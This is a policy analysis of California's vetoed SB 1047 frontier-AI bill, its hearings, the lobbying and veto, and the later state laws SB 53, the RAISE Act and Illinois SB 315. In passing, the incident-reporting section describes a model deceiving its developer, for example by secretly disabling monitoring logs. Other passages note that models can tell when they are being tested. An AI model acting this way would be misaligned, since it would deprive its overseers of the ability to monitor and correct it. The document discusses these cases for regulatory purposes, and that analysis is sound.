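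Opponents pressed hardest on liability for other people's misuse. On July 2, Bennett said the bill was like making an engine's designer certify that nobody could use the engine to build a dangerous car, and then holding the designer automatically liable. According to CalMatters' transcript, Wiener replied that society does require carmakers and aircraft makers to design engines safely, and that the aim was to reduce the risk of misuse, not to guarantee that it never happens. He also correctly denied that the bill imposed strict liability.

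Wiener was less reliable on who could sue and when. On June 18 he told members that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, and only if the developer had skipped its safety evaluation. The staff analysis for that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), described a power to sue that also covered imminent threats to public safety. The bill also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so completing the evaluation alone would not have protected a developer.

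Wiener then called the bill's liability "dramatically narrower" than existing law. Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked whether the bill would stop other lawsuits, and Wiener admitted that it would not, so developers would have faced the new liability on top of the old. Patterson also said that nobody else had described the bill to him as "light touch", Wiener's favourite phrase for it. His office's press release after the final vote, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, used the phrase again.

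The weather scientist made a more basic objection, that the bill regulated mathematics. The scientist said that AI models run on linear algebra and that the state should use its fraud and cybersecurity laws against people who misuse it. Wiener answered that this algebra was producing models that would change the world. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, agreed that it was math but noted that people had reached the moon before they built today's AI.

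Neither reply addressed the suggestion that the state should regulate uses. A better answer is that a law against cyberattacks punishes the attacker but does not make the developer test anything. The developer's decision to publish a model's weights may be the last chance anyone has to prevent an attack.

Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting. Wiener pointed to social media and data privacy, where he thought legislators had waited too long. Two weeks later Stoica argued for waiting. He said the risks and the tests were both hypothetical, so the state should first pay for research and develop public benchmarks. He expected developers to compete to do well on them, and said legislators could require the tests later if companies did not run them. He added that nobody had regulated cars in 1900. Wiener replied that a massive number of people had died by the time the government regulated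 cars in the 1960s. Hendrycks said voluntary promises were unreliable, since Meta had disbanded its responsible-AI team and safety staff were leaving OpenAI.

Stoica and Painter agreed that the tests were immature. That is a good reason to keep particular tests out of the law, as the bill did, but a weaker argument against requiring developers to choose their own tests and record the results. Stoica also said the bill tried to make models safe by limiting their cost and computing power, but the thresholds only determined which developers had duties.

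Some of the confusion was the legislature's fault. The committee's amendments arrived so late that, the day before the June hearing, Patterson saw people outside his office trying to work out what the changes meant. When Bauer-Kahan asked why companies objected to a bill she thought less demanding than the European Union's AI Act, Daylami said the Chamber of Commerce had not had time to compare the two. Bauer-Kahan apologised for the timetable.

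### What researchers and companies wrote

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the bill in writing. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted Hinton as saying that the bill took "a very sensible approach" and that legislation "with real teeth" was needed to address the risks. Bengio wrote that developers should test AI systems that exceed a certain level of capability, and called the bill a practical way to make that happen.

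Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed SB 1047. He argued that governments should regulate applications of AI, not research and development, and he thought the existential risk that motivated the bill was an illusion. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, also distinguished between the technology and its applications. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that the motor's maker cannot control which.

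Fei-Fei Li, another Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would hurt open-source development and university research, because developers would hold back models that others might misuse. In April, Senate staff had quoted her on the shortage of computing power at universities, which CalCompute was meant to relieve.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter of August 21, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. Anthropic wrote to Wiener on July 23 that it would support the bill if he changed it. After the August amendments, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it said it was not certain.

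Legislators could not have settled the matter by credentials, since three people who had shared the Turing Award disagreed. Several of the writers also had a stake in the outcome. Meta published open-weight models, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to comply with the law.

The opponents' arguments also differed. LeCun doubted that the danger existed, so no amendment could have satisfied him. Li and Ng objected more to holding developers responsible for what other people did, which legislators could address by amending the bill. But Li's article and OpenAI's letter came after the committees had finished their hearings on the bill's substance, so they cannot explain the changes in June.

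### What changed, and who changed it

The bill lost or softened most of its disputed provisions between March and August, but its rules on audits became stricter.

| Provision | March 20 text | After the June 18 hearing | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding that a model is safe | Exempted the developer from most duties | Abolished | None |
| Official guidance and industry practice | Developers had to follow it | Developers had to consider it | Developers had to consider it |
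| Shutdown | All copies on all computers | Copies the developer controlled | Copies the developer controlled |
| Frontier Model Division | In the Department of Technology | In the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | None, but a nine-member board |
| Compliance documents | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed under penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory from 2026 |

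The positive safety determination was a developer's finding that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in a model, with a margin for safety. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition called it a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model it has not trained. The day after the April hearing, CalChamber (2024) reported that the bill would require this finding before training. Senate staff had already explained that it would not. The developer only had to decide whether it could make the finding, and if not, it could still train the model under safeguards.

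By June, Wiener had renamed the finding the "limited duty exemption", and the coalition had sent the Assembly almost the same paragraph. This time the committee's staff agreed. Their analysis quoted the letter at length before explaining why the committee would abolish the exemption, which is strong evidence that the letter had influence. But the coalition gained little because the staff also thought it made no sense to exempt any model of this size, so the new text required every developer of a covered model to write a safety protocol and assess the risks.

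The March text required developers to follow all "covered guidance", which included state and federal guidance, industry best practices and the work of standard-setting bodies. The coalition complained that nobody could tell which practices and bodies counted. Wiener had left the wording open because the field was changing, but the Senate's staff found it "arguably overly vague". In June the Assembly committee amended the bill so that developers had to consider the guidance rather than follow it. The coalition probably contributed to this change, although the evidence is mostly that its complaint came first.

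It is much clearer that open-source developers influenced the shutdown rule. They had asked how they could switch off copies that other people had downloaded. Bauer-Kahan said on June 18 that the committee had responded by limiting the rule to copies under the developer's control. Wiener said the same on July 2, but added that he had always intended this limit.

The June amendments still left the original developer of an open-weight model responsible for a fine-tuned copy until someone had used 3 × 10^25 operations to alter it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety over that much additional training. A leaked estimate put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff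 put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth as much data. The committee allowed the state to adjust the fine-tuning threshold from 2027 but did not change who was responsible.

Umberg influenced the powers of the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office. In April he suggested letting it update the compute threshold, which Wiener said he had not really considered. The June amendments gave the division this power from 2027. The change addressed the coalition's complaint that the threshold would become obsolete, but Daylami then objected to the division's "expanded authority".

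In August Wiener agreed to drop the division. Several earlier criticisms may have persuaded him, but the record does not show which mattered most. In April Senator Dave Min had doubted that California could regulate such a complicated field well on a limited budget. In June Irwin had asked whether the division could hire enough experts, and suggested giving it fewer jobs. In July Anthropic had asked Wiener in a letter to remove it entirely.

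The August amendments also removed the penalty of perjury. The coalition had warned of criminal liability in its June letter, and Bennett raised it again in July, describing the requirement as a duty to certify that a model would never lead to certain outcomes. The bill actually required a company officer to certify compliance with it, and perjury normally requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have been a crime. The objection probably led to the change anyway. Calvin credited the August amendments to conversations with industry, academic and open-source groups, which is too general to show who persuaded Wiener on this point.

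Anthropic had more influence than any other company over the bill's rules on enforcement before harm occurred. Its July letter asked for much tighter limits on the state's power to act that early. Brookings credited Anthropic with the limits in the final text, but the company got only part of what it wanted, because the attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm.

Supporters changed the bill too. In April the Future of Life Institute wrote that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework" and asked for audits by the state or certified outsiders. Senate staff thought independent audits might be critical, and the Assembly committee required them. The institute also wanted legislators to remove the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, but they kept it.

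The Assembly committee's staff found some serious mistakes on their own. The June 5 text counted a harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The staff noticed that this might exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, because the robot's creator could have stabbed people just as easily without it. They also found that a developer could have avoided most of its duties by copying a model onto different hardware, since the bill would have treated the copy as a derivative. No witness at the April or June hearing mentioned either problem.

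### How the predictions turned out

Supporters said in 2024 that existing models could not cause a catastrophe but that the next generation might. Chamber of Progress called these threats "imagined", with "no basis in reality". o3's virology score and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview suggest that the supporters' forecast was more accurate. They are evidence of what models can do, but not of how likely a disaster is.

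The coalition predicted that compute thresholds would be obsolete within a year, but California still used a threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. The prediction was partly right about the technology, because the size of a model's main training run has become a poorer guide to how dangerous the model is.

The March text of SB 1047 had partly addressed this problem by also covering models that developers could expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The coalition and the Senate's staff both found this test unclear, and Wiener had dropped it by June. Without it, the bill was easier to apply but more likely to miss models that reached the same performance with less computation.

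Painter's cost estimate is the hardest to check, because public figures on what developers spend on these tests are scarce. The tests probably now make up a smaller percentage of the cost of the largest training runs, whose budgets have grown. But he was estimating the cost of finding early evidence that a model lacked a capability, and such evidence has become harder to get. Anthropic could not get enough to satisfy itself for Claude Opus 4, and researchers have found that models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. A few weeks of tests may still cost a few million dollars, but the results are now weaker evidence that a capability is absent.

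Stoica predicted that if the bill passed, everyone would be using open-source models from overseas, probably from China, within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested. Chinese developers already had three of the top six open models in the ranking that Stoica cited in July 2024, and they continued to advance without the bill. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model.

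## Why was SB 1047 vetoed, and do the reasons hold?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it regulated AI models based on their size and cost rather than their danger. He identified real gaps in the bill, and some of his reasons look stronger in 2026 than in 2024. But they mostly support passing a broader law rather than no law. Technology companies and members of Congress also pressed him for a veto, though no public record shows how much that mattered.

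### The argument of the veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, presented a choice between regulating a model by the cost and number of computations behind it and regulating it by its "actual risks". He preferred the latter, and his case rested on five premises:

- Size and cost are poor measures of danger.
- Smaller, specialised models may prove as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so.
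- The setting matters. A law should consider whether people use a system in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
- A law that covers only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.
- Rules should follow evidence, including an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and what they can do.

Newsom also accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed with Senator Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, whereas OpenAI had argued that frontier AI was a federal matter.

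The veto message leaves out the objections that opponents pressed hardest in committee. It does not mention open-weight models or liability for other people's misuse, and it refers to innovation only in general terms.

### Can a compute threshold find dangerous models?

Hooker (2024) had already argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

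Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had neglected the purpose of thresholds, which is to select models for testing, not to measure how dangerous they are. Similarly, the Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets without assuming that any of them is about to fail. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also recommends using compute as a first filter, but not to determine whether a risk is acceptable.

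SB 1047 was largely consistent with that distinction, because its ban on release depended on a model's risk, not its size. Newsom said he wanted a similar standard, so the choice he presented was partly false.

Regulating by actual risk alone also has a practical problem, because someone has to measure the risk first. Developers get test results only after at least some training, which is too late to decide who must protect a model from theft when training begins. Testing every model would also burden small firms most. If tests cost $1 million, which is within the range METR's Chris Painter gave the Assembly, they would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but 20 per cent to the cost of a $5 million one.

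SB 1047 did rely more heavily on its compute threshold than Heim and Koessler recommend. They would let a threshold trigger precautions if developers could later drop the unnecessary ones. Under the final bill, a developer whose tests found no danger would still have needed annual audits and compliance statements. This burden would have spread as more models crossed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, although the bill's cost threshold would have excluded some of them, and the state could have raised the compute threshold from 2027.

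### Smaller models

Newsom's warning about smaller models has held up best. *Beyond Training* describes four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a compute threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use more computation when the model answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

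Even Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the high end, a model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26.

However, the gains level off as a model uses more computation to answer a question, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computation might be unable to make good use of most of it.

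Large models could still be dangerous even if some small ones were too. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the most advanced models, and that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Later evidence fits this. The most prominent warnings about biology and hacking have come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the largest models, although they also test and publish more than many developers. Watching the largest models could therefore give the state some warning before smaller ones catch up.

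A legislature worried about small models could extend the law to cover them. Biden's executive order did this for models trained on biological data by setting a much lower threshold for them. Newsom could not amend SB 1047 himself, so in September 2024 he could only sign a bill with incomplete coverage or veto it and leave no coverage. His objection to leaving out small models would have been more useful in the spring, when legislators were still rewriting the bill.

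### Does the setting matter?

The harms that Colorado's law addressed depend heavily on what a model is used for. The same model that harmlessly drafts a lunch menu can unfairly keep someone from getting a job when it ranks applicants. Catastrophic misuse does not depend on the setting in this way, because a person who wants help making a pathogen needs only an ordinary chat window, which no list of high-risk settings is likely to include.

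Where a model is used matters more for loss of control. A model that runs part of a power grid can do more damage when it goes wrong than the same model writing advertisements. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes a similar but broader argument to Newsom's, criticising policymakers for defining the frontier by computing power instead of by systems' effects in real operations. But lawmakers trying to prevent a catastrophe cannot wait to observe those effects, as Newsom accepted.

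Newsom also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This was misleading, because the duties fell on the model's developer. A shop that used the model to write product descriptions would have had none.

### False security and missing evidence

Newsom gave no evidence that SB 1047 would make people complacent. Any partial law carries that risk, including the 17 AI bills he had signed in the previous month. The public could also take false comfort from the companies' voluntary promises, which remained in place after the veto.

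A stronger version of his argument is that SB 1047 would have required developers to publish safety protocols and audit reports while the underlying tests were immature, and people might have read those documents as proof that a model was safe. This concern is more serious now than it was in 2024 because models can often detect when they are being tested.

Newsom's demand for evidence was partly circular. The companies that build frontier models hold much of the best evidence about them, and SB 1047 would have required those companies to run tests and record the results. Waiting for that evidence before requiring companies to produce it may delay regulation for a long time.

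Newsom's veto message did cite other sources, including the federal AI Safety Institute and the risk analyses his own agencies were carrying out. On the day of the veto he also signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the Office of Emergency Services had begun with energy, and Newsom told it to examine water next and then communications. These assessments could help the state prepare for cyberattacks, but they would reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

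### Lobbying and politics

On August 15, 2024, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote a letter opposing the bill. They argued that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill largely ignored demonstrable harms such as deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Lofgren also personally urged state legislators to reject the bill before a key vote, according to White and Korte's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (Politico, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, opposed the bill as well.

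The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. On September 6 the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom for a veto, complaining of "unrealistic guarantees" and liability "regardless of culpability". Both complaints misdescribed the bill, whose central standard was reasonable care. Two days before the veto, Brookings warned Newsom that opponents had misrepresented the bill and urged him to base his decision on its text.

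The lobbying and donation figures are harder to interpret. Meta and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying California's government in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). But that sum also covered dozens of other policies, and the period ended two months before the bill reached Newsom. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall. One of them, Ron Conway, opposed the bill.

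Supporters lobbied too. Elon Musk and more than a hundred Hollywood figures backed the bill, according to Fortune (2024). Days before the veto, Newsom said that with a bill like this, the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was". He also said publicly that he wanted to maintain California's dominance in AI.

Commentators have inferred other motives for the veto. White and Korte quote Catie Stewart, a consultant who once worked for Wiener, suggesting that a politician who might run for president would hesitate to anger technology donors. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* makes a similar accusation and notes that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. In KQED's *California Blinks*, the political scientist Thad Kousser says instead that officials who could not judge the technical claims may have thought a veto was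 safer.

These explanations are plausible, but there is no direct evidence of what persuaded Newsom. He had defied the industry that year by signing a law against "addictive feeds" for children, which the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed. In his veto message he complained, as the House Democrats had, that the science was immature, but so many opponents said this that it is little evidence that the Democrats influenced him.

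Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his office while the bill was in the legislature. If he was right, Newsom passed up the chance to ask for amendments on the points he later criticised. That weakens the claim that those flaws alone led him to veto the bill, though a busy governor may have good reason not to engage with a bill that might still fail.

### The expert group

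When he announced the veto, Newsom also named three academics to help develop new guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former California Supreme Court justice; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Li's appointment annoyed the bill's supporters because she had opposed SB 1047 and had an AI start-up. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, told Politico she doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li answered that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the experts who were building AI.

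The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, who had testified against it. The report took no position on any particular bill.

Newsom had asked for a trajectory analysis of frontier models. The group instead drew mainly on existing research, especially the international report led by Bengio, and on the history of other technologies. It argued that AI science was too immature for policymakers to rely only on experiments and observed harms, so they should also use historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests. As an example, the group pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode.

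One historical case was the early internet. Researchers had warned about its security for years before 1988, when a graduate student's worm compromised 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, the weaknesses were expensive to remove. The other main cases were tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies privately confirmed dangers that they publicly called uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should act early, require disclosure and have someone independent check what companies disclose.

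Some commenters objected that AI companies publish far more about safety than tobacco companies did, and the authors agreed that the motives might differ. Another weakness in the choice of cases is that all of them involve harms that proved real, so they cannot show how often early warnings are wrong or how harmful it is to act on false ones.

### What the report recommended

The case for transparency began with how little developers disclosed. A 2024 index scored 14 major developers on openness, and they averaged 34 per cent on training data, 31 per cent on how they reduced risks and 15 per cent on their models' effects on society. Bommasani and colleagues argued that publishing this information would be fairly cheap because companies already had much of it.

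Disclosure cannot reveal dangers that the developer has not found, so the group also wanted outsiders to test models. Companies' terms of service often prohibited such research, and the group favoured legal protection for people who did it in the public interest, like the protection for people who look for security flaws in software. It also suggested that lawmakers consider protecting employees who gave warnings in good faith even when no law had been broken, for example if a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy.

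The group's incident-reporting system would require reports from developers and invite them from users. It would start with a short list of harms so that trivial reports did not bury serious ones. The group acknowledged that even mandatory systems in other fields, such as those for bad reactions to vaccines, miss many events, and that an agency needs staff to investigate the reports it receives.

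On thresholds, the group compared four approaches:

| Basis | Example | When it can be known | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small firms with powerful models |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Predicts risk poorly and dates quickly |
| Model | Score on a hacking test | After training | Few tests are trustworthy enough |
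| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open-weight models may not know |

No threshold is best for every purpose, so the group advised lawmakers to choose one that fits the law's aim and to let the measure itself be replaced, not just the number. The European Union's AI Act has some of this flexibility. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, but regulators can consider other criteria, and a scientific panel can flag dangerous models below that threshold.

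### How the report bears on the veto

The report supports Newsom's view that cost and compute are inadequate on their own. It also supports his warning about overlooked developers, citing DeepSeek, a small company with an influential and potentially risky model. It partly supports his point about the settings where AI is used, saying that a model's use and reach could justify closer scrutiny. But it keeps compute as a possible first filter, as SB 1047 did.

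The group shared the concern about false security, because people might mistake test results for assurances of safety. It proposed disclosing how rigorous and independent the tests were. That is an argument for better reporting requirements, which SB 1047 would have begun to establish.

The report most seriously weakens the premise that rules should wait for better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the opportunity to act "may not remain open indefinitely" and recommended policies that generate evidence as well as respond to it. They also found that evidence of serious risk had grown since the veto.

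Much of what the group recommended had been in SB 1047, including published safety practices, outside checks, whistleblower protection and incident reports. But the group did not recommend the bill's penalties or its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Nine days after the veto, in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) had urged lawmakers to keep the bill's "trust but verify" approach. Klaus then helped write the group's report, which used the same phrase.

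Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on the report but kept SB 1047's compute threshold. He evidently did not find such a threshold unacceptable in itself.

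## How do the state frontier AI laws work, and what can they not reach?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. None bans the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. The laws do much less to constrain models that a company uses only internally, foreign developers and copies of open-weight models.

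### California's SB 53

Senator Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Economic Security California Action and Encode (formerly Encode Justice) sponsored both bills. The California Legislature's Senate floor analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists the Secure AI Project as the third sponsor of SB 53.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reprints, applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It has no cost threshold, so a developer who trains such a model for $90 million is no longer exempt. The total also includes the developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its main run and another 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is a frontier model. The computation a model uses while answering still does not count.

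Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised $2 billion from investors but had little revenue would not qualify.

The law is about catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

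- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition is narrower than SB 1047's in some ways. Its damage threshold is twice as high, and it seems to leave out cyberattacks in which criminals closely direct the model, whereas SB 1047 covered models that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

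A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten topics. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains mostly basic product information, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part in them. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement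 was reasonable and made in good faith.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of their discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only four kinds of event qualify:

- access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, without permission, if it results in death or injury
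- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last of these covers a near miss. For example, a developer would have to report a model that secretly switched off the logs its engineers used to monitor it, but only if this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen during a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

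SB 53's main whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may warn the attorney general or federal authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. An engineer in another department has to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 1047 would have protected that engineer, as well as contractors, for warning of a danger that involved no legal violation.

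### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. That version was much closer to SB 1047. It prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, required safeguards to prevent such a risk.

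Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to replace most of it. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text copies California's definitions and drops the ban on release (New York State Senate, 2026). It also lowers the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, so a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

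The frameworks required by California and New York cover the same ten topics, and Morrison Foerster calls them identical. But New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer handles those topics, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches them. New York's attorney general may therefore find it easier to challenge a vague framework.

New York also has a shorter reporting deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with that office every two years naming their owners and contacts, and they share the cost of running the office. The office can write regulations and add reporting requirements, so New York can adjust some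 of the law without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's main definitions.

The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections. It exempts accredited New York colleges doing academic research.

### Illinois' SB 315

Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois followed it closely in SB 315. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

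The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, combines California's whistleblower rules with New York's 72-hour deadline, filing requirement and penalties. It also requires an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York does. Incident reporting begins on January 1, 2027, but developers have until January 1, 2028 to publish a framework and start the audits.

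Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that a common state model is emerging from the three laws. The laws' common definitions are convenient for developers because one framework should satisfy most of the requirements in all three states.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations, with a link to New York | Over 10^26 operations |
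| Developers with the full duties | All developers of covered models | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Published plan | Safety protocol, written before training | Framework | Detailed framework | Framework, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
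| Outside audit | Every year | Voluntary | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Mainly staff who manage the risk of critical incidents | No provision | Mainly staff who manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
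| Start | Penalties from January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties in 2028 |

### Who checks the developers?

In Illinois, a developer must give its auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

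The audit covers compliance, not the model's safety. If a company promised in its framework to spend two weeks testing for biological dangers, the auditor would check that it did. The auditor could recommend improvements to the company's compliance procedures but could not delay a release on the grounds that two weeks was too short. The state may also see less than the auditor does, since the act gives the attorney general access to the report "with redactions".

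An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). California took up audits again in 2026 with two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) and AB 1405 the same day.

SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must set up the system by January 1, 2028, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported.

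Neither bill requires frontier developers to hire anyone. The office of Senator McNerney, SB 813's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. Amendments on August 24 removed a proposed state commission on AI standards and made clear that developers do not need an audit to operate in California. BSA welcomed those changes but still thought a California-only scheme was premature.

California will approve auditors but not require developers to use them, while Illinois will require audits but not keep a list of approved auditors. The two schemes could work well together if developers hire California-approved organisations for their Illinois audits. A bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) on May 15 would combine both features by requiring annual verification from the start and, from 2029, allowing only state-accredited verifiers.

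### From preventing harm to disclosing risk

SB 1047 would have imposed a duty to prevent harm. The three later laws instead require developers to describe their precautions and follow them. A developer that releases a dangerous model in line with its published framework has probably not violated any of these laws.

One argument for this approach is that the tests are still immature, so it is hard for a legislature to choose the right ones or for a jury to decide whether a risk was "unreasonable". Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies' methods and criticise the weak ones. They may also help the state learn what a sensible minimum would be, which fits the 2025 expert report's advice to adopt policies that generate evidence.

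Disclosure rules are also easier to enforce. California's attorney general can win a case under SB 53 by showing that a company didn't do what it promised, without proving that anyone was in danger. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a late or careless document might have gone unpunished. SB 53 also gives legal force to promises that companies had made voluntarily and could have quietly abandoned.

The main weakness is that the developer chooses what to promise. Suppose one company commits to six weeks of testing before each release and another to three days. If both test for a week, only the first has broken the law. This gives lawyers a reason to recommend modest commitments. Public criticism encourages stronger ones, but it is unlikely to matter much to a company whose customers care mainly about price and performance.

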